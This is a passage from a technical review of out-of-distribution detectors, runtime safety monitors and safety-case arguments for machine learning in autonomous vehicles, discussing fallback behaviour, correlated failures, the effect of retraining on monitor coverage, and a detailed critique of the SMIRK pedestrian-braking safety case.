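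By these percentages, PEDM raised its alarm in time in about 122 of the 198 dangerous attempts. In the other 76, freezing the arm could not have prevented an accident in 47, and PEDM raised its alarm too late or not at all in about 29. In this experiment, a better fallback could therefore have prevented more of the remaining accidents than a better detector. Average timely detection ranged from 52% to 65% across the three detectors, which also raised alarms in 81% to 85% of the cases that needed no intervention. Many of those alarms were correct as OOD detections because the object had changed, but the arm would have managed without intervention. *Safety Monitoring of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) instead uses a monitor that learns to predict safety violations directly.

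### Fallbacks that look for a way out

After a rejection, a car can do more than stop. *AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a system that checks every path proposed by a car's driving network before the car follows it, using rules about collisions, the drivable area, the time to a possible collision, lane keeping and progress. If no path passes, a model that interprets images and text chooses a manoeuvre, such as braking, creeping forward, going around an obstacle or reversing. The same rules check the new path, and the model tries again if that path fails. Rules applied to a description of the scene, not an OOD score, trigger this fallback.

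The researchers added this system to three driving networks and tested them in Fail2Drive, a simulated benchmark that pairs ordinary routes with unusual versions of them. Its creators had found that seven driving models performed 16.3% worse on average on the unusual routes. With the added system, all three networks completed more routes, mostly because they avoided collisions. Collisions with pedestrians and animals nearly disappeared. But in some cases the car avoided a collision and ended up stopped, because the system found no acceptable manoeuvre. In a second simulator, the rides also became less comfortable.

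The rules check both the original path and the recovery path against the same description of the scene. If a pedestrian is missing from that description, the rules can approve either path. To reduce this risk, the system compares camera and LiDAR data and uses the image-and-text model to check for missed or falsely detected objects. (LiDAR measures distances with laser light.)

A planner can also prepare the fallback before any alarm. *AutoAgent0* cites a 2023 method, Fallback-Safe MPC, that combines a calibrated perception monitor with a planner that keeps a fallback feasible. A car that works this way might slow down before a blind bend so that it can still stop if its detector rejects the next image. This reduces the harm F after a rejection, but the car drives more slowly even when nothing is wrong.

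*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that a car can be safe at every moment and still be unable to complete its trip. In simulations with deliberately faulty driving commands, its monitor rejected commands that would make it impossible either to stay safe or to reach the trip's goal. Success depended on both early detection and an effective fallback.

### Why the two failure rates do not multiply

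A network and its detector form a two-part protection system. An error gets through if the network is wrong and the detector fails to reject it. Let n(x) be the probability that the network is wrong on inputs of kind x, and u(x) the probability that the detector would miss such an error. Averaged over all kinds of input, the probability of joint failure is

P(both fail) = E[n(x)·u(x)] = E[n(x)]·E[u(x)] + Cov(n(x), u(x)).

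The covariance is positive if the network and the detector tend to fail on the same kinds of input. Multiplying their average failure rates gives the correct probability that both fail only if the covariance is zero.

Suppose that a car faces a low sun in 1% of its images, and that glare affects both the network and the detector.

| Kind of image | Share | Network wrong | Detector would miss the error | Both fail |
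|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 0.1% | 4% | 0.004% |
| Facing a low sun | 1% | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Average over all images | 100% | 1.0% | 4.8% | 0.72% |

The product of the two averages is 0.048%, but the true rate of joint failure is 0.72%, fifteen times as high. At ten images a second, the car would act on about 260 wrong outputs an hour instead of 17. An engineer might get the 4.8% figure by inserting artificial errors into images of every kind and counting how many the detector misses, but the detector misses 72% of the errors the network really makes.

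If a second sensor unaffected by glare missed 4.8% of errors on both kinds of image, the product would be correct. If it missed a smaller share of errors in low sun than elsewhere, the covariance would be negative and the product too high. In the driving study by Henriksson and colleagues, the score worked worst where the networks did, which suggests a positive covariance for scores computed from a network's own outputs.

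### Retraining the network changes the value of its monitor

This dependence also means that a monitor's success rate can change when nobody has touched the monitor. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, examined a tempting shortcut, which is to measure a monitor's coverage once and reuse it for every new version of the network. They use "coverage" for the share of otherwise certain crashes that the monitor prevents, not for the share of accepted inputs. The crash rate of the whole vehicle is then

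crashes per km = (crashes per km without the monitor) × (1 − monitor coverage).

Their simulated car had a network that learned to drive by reinforcement learning and a separate monitor that braked when LiDAR data showed an obstacle too close ahead. The monitor used no machine learning, and it was not an OOD detector because it did not score how unfamiliar its inputs were. The researchers saved the network at five stages of training and tested each version on the same 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 trips with four levels of traffic and four random variations.

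They first let each version of the network drive without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. Then they replayed the recorded drive exactly and allowed the monitor to brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. If the monitor had been free to brake earlier, a false alarm might have slowed the car so that it never reached the same danger. The table compares the second and fifth versions.

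| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor (2nd, 5th) | Monitor coverage (2nd, 5th) | Crashes per km with monitor (2nd, 5th) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50, 0.29 | 76%, 57% | 0.120, 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48, 0.32 | 73%, 54% | 0.130, 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69, 0.51 | 75%, 60% | 0.173, 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74, 0.55 | 74%, 60% | 0.192, 0.220 |

The fifth version of the network drove more safely than the second without the monitor, but crashed more often than the second with the monitor in all four kinds of traffic. In traffic with twice as many vehicles, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second without the monitor and 18% more often with it. An engineer who reused the second version's coverage for the fifth would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre, 39% below the simulated figure of 0.174.

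Lower coverage does not by itself make a vehicle more dangerous. Suppose a network would cause 100 crashes and the monitor prevents 80. If retraining removes 60 of those 80 and no others, coverage falls from 80% to 50% (20 of 40), but 20 crashes still happen. Crashes increase, as they did between the second and fifth versions, only if the newer network causes more crashes that the monitor can't prevent.

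Terrosi and colleagues present this as proof that the effect exists and do not claim to estimate how common it is. Their car was far too dangerous for real roads, and a more mature network might behave differently. They also favored the monitor by letting it brake only when a crash was imminent, so its braking could not cause one. The monitor raised false alarms in 0.4% to 1% of the simulation steps, or 144 to 360 an hour at ten steps a second. In a real car, some of those could cause rear-end collisions, which the researchers say often followed hard braking in road tests of some autonomous vehicles.

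They conclude that a manufacturer has to test the network and the monitor together after every change to the network. This is at least as important for an OOD detector, because retraining can also change its scores, as the Henriksson group's 2021 comparison showed.

### Evidence from a factory

All of the driving and robot-arm results in this section come from simulators. *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) describes a monitor for a network that helps Renault inspect welds on car axles. The network works well only within certain limits of brightness and blur, so the monitor rejects images outside those limits. LNE, a French testing institute, checked it independently on 11,000 images with different amounts of darkness, excess light or motion blur.

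The monitor caught 90% to 100% of the clearly degraded images, depending on the type of problem. But 21% to 32% of its alarms were for images with little or no degradation, and Kaakai and Raffi say later versions need to reduce this share. The test did not measure how many wrong weld classifications the monitor would have prevented. In a factory, the fallback can be a person rechecking the weld, so a false alarm takes some time but endangers nobody. The same share of false alarms would be much harder to accept in a car that braked at every alarm.

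Kaakai and Raffi write that, in their industrial experience, a single wrong prediction doesn't lead directly to an accident, because engineers design systems without single points of failure. They worry more about errors that persist, since another part of the system may fail in the meantime. They propose monitoring recent outputs and likely future ones as well as the current input, though they had results only for the current input. They also recommend that a monitor share no failure modes with the network it checks and add no unacceptable risk. In a road vehicle, engineers could check whether the monitor adds such risk by recording every rejection, the car's response and the outcome, including any unnecessary braking.

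## Writing the evidence into a safety case

Records of rejections and their outcomes support a safety claim only if an argument connects them to harm on the road. Researchers have had few complete arguments of this kind to examine, so *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents one for the pedestrian emergency-braking system SMIRK, with its code and data. The test counts show what an OOD detector can contribute to a safety case, and how one can meet its requirements while making a hazard worse.

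### An emergency brake with an open safety case

SMIRK is driver-assistance software that exists only in a simulator. It can only brake, and the driver does everything else. The team deliberately limited SMIRK's operational design domain (ODD) to a single-lane country road through green fields, in clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, at speeds up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

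The team followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out. It combines reusable argument patterns with a process for producing the evidence that they need. The process has six stages:

1. Scoping: engineers work out which of the system's safety requirements the machine-learning component has to meet.
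2. Requirements: they turn these into specific requirements on the model.
3. Data: they specify and collect data for development, internal testing and final verification.
4. Learning: they train the model and test it internally.
5. Verification: they test it on data that had no influence on training.
6. Deployment: they integrate the model and test the whole system in its ODD.

Each stage produces its own part of the argument, and the full process requires 34 documents, datasets and other items. Borg and colleagues remark that even SMIRK's tiny ODD led to a large safety case.

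When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a YOLOv5 network looks for a pedestrian in the latest camera image. If the network finds one, an autoencoder checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data. A few rules then check for anything physically impossible, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. SMIRK brakes at full power only if the detection passes all these checks.

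A rejection therefore prevents braking. The detector also never receives an image in which the network has missed a pedestrian, so it cannot correct that error.

The team identified two hazards. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the outcome may well be fatal, but the driver can still brake. If it brakes for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking, the outcome can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it. They added the detector to prevent ghost braking. In the deployment argument, they state that the acceptable response to a rejected image is not to brake and to leave control to the driver. This leaves an attentive driver no worse off than in a car without SMIRK, but a driver who has come to rely on the system may be worse off.

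### Requirements and results

The main numerical requirements apply to objects that the car would hit within four seconds:

- The component shall identify pedestrians within 80 metres with an accuracy of 93%.
- It shall miss no more than 7% within 50 metres.
- It shall produce no more than one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres.
- In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, it shall not miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in more than one image.

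Other requirements cover speed and accuracy of position, and robustness to a pedestrian's pose, size and appearance.

The autoencoder compresses its input by almost 97%, reconstructs it and uses the mean squared error as the OOD score. The team first scored whole camera images, which looked promising for major changes such as nightfall or heavy fog, but a small object in the road barely changed the score. They therefore switched to the part of the image inside the network's bounding box, stretched to a fixed shape. They turned the detector off for objects less than 10 metres away because it was unreliable at close range, where they had little training data. Once the detector has rejected an object, SMIRK ignores that object for the rest of the encounter.

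The simulator had eight pedestrian figures and five basic shapes. The team trained the model on three figures and a cylinder, and tested it internally on two other figures, a sphere and a cone. They kept a businesswoman, a child, a male construction worker, a cube and a pyramid for verification. Engineers who had not helped develop the model ran the verification. The table counts images within 50 metres. Its "false detections" include boxes that overlap the real pedestrian too little.

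| Test | False detections without detector | False detections with detector | Missed pedestrians without detector | Missed pedestrians with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal (61,845 images) | 186 | 13 | 173 | 193 |
| Verification (92,592 images) | 178 | 21 | 165 | 2,927 |

(One of the published tables gives the last figure as 2,972, but the other counts fit only 2,927.)

On the internal test data, the detector removed 173 false detections and rejected 20 correct ones. On the verification data, it removed 157 and rejected 2,762, or about 18 correct detections for each false one removed. That ratio depends on the mix of objects in the test set, where 97% of the images show pedestrians. It might be lower on a real country road, where animals and lost cargo may be more common than people. But the share of pedestrians that SMIRK misses does not depend on that mix, and it rose from 0.2%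 to 3.2%.

This is still below the 7% limit, and Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements. Their published figures contradict that conclusion in two places.

SMIRK's requirement on sequences allows at most 1% of them to contain two or more misses, but the results table gives the limit as 3%. In verification, 0.13% of sequences had two or more misses without the detector, and 2.3% did with it. The detector therefore causes SMIRK to fail the requirement as written, although it still meets the limit in the results table.

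The other problem is how often SMIRK misses the construction worker. Over all distances, misses rose from 54 to 2,600 for him, but only from 74 to 87 for the businesswoman. Combined with the counts for images within 50 metres, these figures imply that SMIRK missed him in 8% to 9% of those images, above the 7% limit. The safety case also requires SMIRK to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance. Borg and colleagues identify children as the most troublesome group and show that SMIRK meets its requirements for them, but they do not repeat this check for the construction worker.

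SMIRK's operational design domain includes road workers. The detector presumably rejected this one because he didn't look like the two men and one woman in its training images. An OOD detector is supposed to reject unfamiliar inputs, but here the rejection stops the car from braking for him. Training on all eight figures would probably reduce the problem, but it would leave no new figures in the simulator for an independent test.

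The team also tested the complete system. In 25 scenarios with a pedestrian, SMIRK always began to brake at the first opportunity, and it avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. SMIRK never braked in 13 scenarios with basic shapes, and it also passed versions of all 38 scenarios with small random changes. Only four of the 25 pedestrian scenarios featured the construction worker. If the detector rejected him at the decisive moment in 9% of encounters, all four tests would still succeed about two times in three.

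### What a simulator can support

Borg and colleagues argue that they have provided enough evidence that SMIRK's machine learning is safe within its ODD. They also write that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. The two statements are consistent because the ODD consists of scenes in one simulator, where little varies between runs except the pedestrian or shape and the clouds.

The simulated setting weakens the evidence about unfamiliar objects most. A camera on a real road records countless things that aren't pedestrians, but the simulator contains only what the team puts there, and the unfamiliar objects in the tests were cubes, pyramids, spheres and cones. With the detector switched on, SMIRK mistook no cubes or pyramids for pedestrians in the verification data. However, the thousands of images without a pedestrian come largely from 40 simulated crossings. If those crossings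 were random draws from the conditions of use, 40 successes would show with 95% confidence that SMIRK mistakes such shapes for pedestrians in fewer than about 7% of encounters, but they would provide no estimate for other objects, such as a deer or a rolling tyre.

The radar data are also simplified. All pedestrians have the same radar signature, and all shapes share a basic spherical one. According to the paper, more elaborate signatures might have changed the system tests. Earlier work by the same team found that similar tests can have considerably different results in different simulators.

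A safety case for a real product would also need someone to take responsibility for it. Borg and colleagues' industrial partners were so wary of appearing liable that the team removed most of the information about who contributed what. The team accepts that this threatens the validity of its work.

### Premises that an argument leaves out

SMIRK's safety case presents its arguments as diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation, in which each claim is supported by smaller claims and ultimately by evidence. A diagram can look complete even when its evidence does not establish its top claim. Cheng, Schuster and Burton showed this in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) by translating a small argument into formal logic and checking it with theorem-proving software.

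Their example concerns the boxes that a network draws around pedestrians. If a box is too small, a car that steers just past it may hit the pedestrian. They therefore enlarge every box by the largest factors needed on the training images, for example to 1.9 times its width and 1.2 times its height. The goal is that the enlarged box covers the pedestrian in every image from the ODD. At first they offered two pieces of support:

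- The training data faithfully represent the ODD.
- On the training images, the enlarged box always covers the box that the annotators drew.

The goal did not follow from these, because the network's box might cover the annotators' box even if the annotators had cut off the pedestrian's arm. The proof worked only after Cheng and colleagues added that the annotated box always contains the whole pedestrian, and that if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C.

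A formal proof does not make its premises true. To keep the example simple, the researchers took "faithfully represent" to mean that anything true of the network on all training images is also true on all images in the ODD. No real dataset guarantees this. The exercise does provide a complete list of what somebody has to show.

It also revealed a problem with calculating confidence in an argument. Some engineers assign a confidence to each piece of evidence and combine these into a confidence in the goal. If both original premises had 100% confidence, the calculation could give the goal 100% as well, even though the goal did not follow from them. The combined figure is therefore at most an upper bound on confidence in the goal.

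The same paper criticises IoU, the measure of overlap behind the risk figures in the driving study. If a predicted box covers only the left 60% of a pedestrian, the IoU is 0.6. If a box contains the whole pedestrian but is two and a half times as large, the IoU is 0.4. A car that stays out of predicted boxes could hit the first pedestrian but not the second. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) similarly argues that researchers who propose a safety method should show both that it measures a specific property of the model well and that it reduces the overall rate of safety-related failures.

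A safety argument can be logically valid and still fail in practice. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which concerns the most advanced general-purpose AI systems, recommends searching for defeaters, credible reasons to doubt a step in the argument. In one of its examples, the developers have incident monitoring and emergency protocols but may still not take a system offline within seven days of detecting a new type of attack. Similarly, a car may have a detector and a fallback but fail to stop in time.

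### A skeleton for the argument

Suppose a manufacturer wants to use a network with an OOD detector in a car for city streets. The top claim might be that the car responds wrongly in at most 1 in 1,000 pedestrian encounters when driving on listed roads at up to 50 km/h, in daylight and clear weather. This limit is only an example, and a real one would have to come from the hazard analysis. The manufacturer can divide the permitted 0.1% among three sources of failure and add a claim about change over time.

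| Sub-claim | Evidence that would support it | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on accepted inputs of familiar kinds cause a wrong response in at most 0.04% of encounters. | Independent encounters from the named domain, recorded after engineers fixed the threshold, with a separate result for each important group of pedestrians | One group has a much higher error rate, or engineers chose the threshold on the test data |
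| Unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts cause a wrong response in at most 0.03%. | Tests for each named kind of novelty, and human checks of a random sample of accepted encounters, with no credit for detecting unnamed kinds | The checks find an unlisted kind of object that the network repeatedly gets wrong |
| Rejections lead to a wrong response in at most 0.03%. | Tests of the whole car from rejection to outcome, and road records that include false alarms | The car rejects an image too late to stop, or brakes unnecessarily and causes a collision |
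| The first three sub-claims remain true while the car is in use. | A joint test of network and detector after every change, continued checks of accepted inputs, and a rule for withdrawing the function | The manufacturer updates the network, moves the camera or meets a new kind of road user without testing again |

A risk–coverage curve belongs in the first row as one way to choose the threshold. The evidence for that row has to come from the network and detector working together, because multiplying their separate failure rates doesn't give the joint failure rate when both fail on the same inputs. The row also needs a check that the detector accepts only inputs from the named domain, the first requirement that Cheng, Wu and colleagues derived from a safety goal.

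The second row covers the term for unfamiliar inputs in the earlier formula for accepted errors. Without this row, the manufacturer would implicitly assume that the road contains no unfamiliar inputs, or that the detector catches all of them.

For SMIRK, the third row would contain the 2,762 rejected detections of real pedestrians. SMIRK's fallback is the driver, so the evidence would have to show how real drivers behave when the car does not brake.

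The three percentages add up to the permitted 0.1%, but the sub-claims do not imply the top claim. In a system like SMIRK, the radar might fail to report a pedestrian, so the network would never receive the image. That encounter involves neither an accepted input nor a rejection, so all three sub-claims could be true while the car hits the pedestrian. The argument also needs a premise that every relevant object reaches the network, with part of the 0.1% set aside for cases where one does not. Another necessary premise is that people judged the test encounters correctly.

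The numbers also determine how much testing the argument needs. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 0.03% takes about 10,000 independent encounters with no failures. But if each of the three sub-claims is shown with 95% confidence, the manufacturer is guaranteed only 85% confidence that all three are true. For 95% confidence overall, each sub-claim needs about 98.3%, which takes about 13,600 encounters without a failure. Testers can use the same encounters for all three sub-claims if they record what happened in each encounter.

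Testing the total directly would take only about 3,000 failure-free encounters. A manufacturer could do both, using the direct test as the main evidence and the separate sub-claims to decide what to retest after a change. For example, if engineers alter only the braking response, the evidence on accepted inputs may still hold, but a new network invalidates the results for all three sub-claims. The direct test covers only the conditions in which the fleet drove, and the manufacturer can use the list of novelties to identify conditions the fleet may not have encountered.

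### A valid wording and an overclaim

The same results can support a sound claim or a misleading one. In SMIRK's verification data, 178 of about 87,000 detections within 50 metres were false before the detector was added, or 0.20%. Afterwards, 21 of about 84,000 were false, or 0.025%. Someone could therefore write:

- "OOD detection makes SMIRK's pedestrian detection eight times as safe."

The arithmetic is correct for accepted detections, but the statement leaves out the pedestrians whom SMIRK now misses. A wording that the data support is longer:

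- "In simulated clear daytime scenes, with figures and shapes absent from the training data, the detector reduced false detections within 50 metres from 178 to 21. It raised the number of images with a missed pedestrian from 165 to 2,927, out of about 87,000. More than nine in ten of the additional misses showed a construction worker."

An engineer can see from the longer version where the result applies and which hazard grew. A complete safety case entry would also include the network version and the threshold, 0.004, because the result holds only for that combination.

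In his list of publications, Henriksson describes outlier detection in the driving study as "a useful safety mechanism to showcase safe usage in safety critical applications". The results support a narrower claim, that rejection with thresholds adjusted to each image met the study's requirements on Cityscapes and, with one exception, on KITTI, but on none of the other datasets.

Hodge and colleagues find this kind of overclaim in other work too. They write that some researchers judge how safely a detector will operate by its recall or accuracy, and so "conflate safe/unsafe with ID/OoD" (ID means in-distribution). A system that works correctly 99% of the time can still be seriously hazardous in the remaining 1%. It is also a mistake to treat every OoD input as unsafe, because a car may handle an unfamiliar scene well.

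They add that most research on OOD detection examines how unfamiliar data affect the machine-learning component, and much less of it examines the effects on the whole system. Published detection studies are therefore least likely to provide evidence for the third row of the skeleton.

### Uses before the car is on the road

Hodge and colleagues review where OOD detection could support the safety argument at each stage of developing an autonomous system. Rejecting inputs during operation is only one of the uses they identify.

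During specification, engineers can set a measurable target, such as a maximum false positive rate at a given true positive rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". They also have to plan early for what the system will do after a detection. Calling a human operator or switching to a fallback requires software and hardware that can respond in time, so the detector affects the design of the whole system.

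During data collection, the same techniques can reveal wrong labels, images from outside the ODD, and gaps in the training set. Some methods generate artificial examples near the edge of the training data, where real ones may be dangerous or expensive to collect. The review cites Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, who compared 20 detection methods and found that wrong labels in the classifier's training data clearly reduced overall detection performance. Many methods could not distinguish familiar images that the classifier got wrong from unfamiliar images.

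During training and verification, high scores can point to parts of the ODD that the network has not learned well. Engineers can then collect more data or restrict the ODD. In SMIRK's case, the rejected construction worker could have prompted either step. The score can be much less reliable for this use than for supporting a claim about missed inputs. If a detector finds only half of the gaps, engineers can still fix those before anyone depends on the system, although they can't conclude that no gaps remain.

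During operation, a monitor can look for both sudden and gradual changes. A lighting failure changes a warehouse robot's images at once, while plant growth changes a farm robot's images over weeks. A gradual change may not make any single image look unusual, so engineers have to compare batches of data with the training set. If they confirm a shift, they may need to collect new training data and retrain the network, in which case they also have to update the ODD and the safety case.

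Hodge and colleagues also distinguish detectors that are part of the network ("filters") from separate models placed around it ("wrappers"). A filter is efficient because the system runs only one model, but its performance depends closely on the network's. SMIRK's autoencoder is a wrapper, so its errors could in principle be unrelated to those of the YOLOv5 network, although SMIRK's developers trained both on the same few figures.

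### Finding what the model has not learned

The construction worker lay inside the domain that SMIRK's engineers had specified but outside what the autoencoder treated as normal. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a position paper for the 2024 SAFECOMP conference, Ryan and McDermid argue that such mismatches are unavoidable because people describe a domain by its roads, weather and road users, while a network processes arrays of numbers. Fog is hard for people but need not be hard for the network, and an ordinary scene may confuse it. They show an example in which a version of YOLOv5 labelled a painting on a building as a bus.

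They fear that engineers who test only against the human description will gain false confidence. They expect more detailed descriptions, more rare cases and more training data to close "at best" a few more gaps, perhaps at a cost out of proportion to the benefit. They would instead put the effort into examining the trained model to find out where it actually works. Engineers would then translate the gaps into terms that a safety analysis can use and look for a remedy elsewhere in the system, retraining the network only if a gap was dangerous and no other remedy was more effective.

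For a gap like SMIRK's, engineers might test which kinds of clothing lead the detector to reject people. If work clothes do, the engineers could switch the detector off for objects that a second sensor identifies as people. That would restore the braking without a new network, as long as the second sensor was reliable.

Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible their approach is. Nobody has a general way to translate a network's internal representation into conditions on the road. Retraining may also move the gaps, so engineers would have to repeat the analysis each time and perhaps change the system's design. Even if the approach found only some of the gaps, it would still produce useful evidence for the second sub-claim, because each gap it found would become a named kind of input that engineers can test.

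### Standards and numerical targets

The SMIRK team followed the process in ISO 21448 at the level of the whole system. This standard covers hazards that arise even when a function works as designed. The team describes the process as a cycle in which engineers analyse each risk and modify the function if the risk is not acceptable. They then test the known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones and estimate how likely the system is to meet an unknown scenario that leads to hazardous behaviour. The remaining risk has to be sufficiently small.

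An OOD detector can serve as one of the modifications, and its rejections may help reveal unknown scenarios. But the estimate of what remains unknown must also include inputs that the detector accepts. The team's account of the cycle includes no minimum detection rate. Borg and colleagues write that standards such as this one state at a high level what a safety case must provide, and that each organisation has to decide how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient. Cheng, Schuster and Burton make much the same point about the 2019 version.

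Henriksson wrote in 2023 that neither ISO 21448 nor ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI in road vehicles that was then in preparation, explains in detail how to evaluate safety measures for deep learning. The older functional-safety standard, ISO 26262, is more specific but fits neural networks badly. Its part on software lists 75 techniques for reducing risk. Henriksson reports that, for hazards at the highest of the standard's four levels, about two thirds of these techniques either do not apply to machine learning or need to be adapted. For example, injecting random faults by changing a few of a network's millions of weights reveals little about how robust the network is, and nobody can try all the combinations.

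Ryan and McDermid see standards for aviation and driving automation converging on a rigorously defined operating domain. They cite a 2024 concept paper on AI from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, and SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation. With a precise domain, engineers know where a detector has to work, but they still need to decide how well. In their own example of a detector requirement, Hodge and colleagues write the letters X and Y in place of the two percentages.

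SMIRK's developers had to choose such numbers themselves. They took the 93% accuracy target from an example in the AMLAS guidance and adapted other targets from earlier research on pedestrian detection. Their feasibility analysis and system tests show that SMIRK can reach the 93% target, but not that the target is strict enough. To justify the 7% limit on missed pedestrians within 50 metres, someone would have to show how often misses at that rate would lead to a collision and how many such collisions are tolerable.
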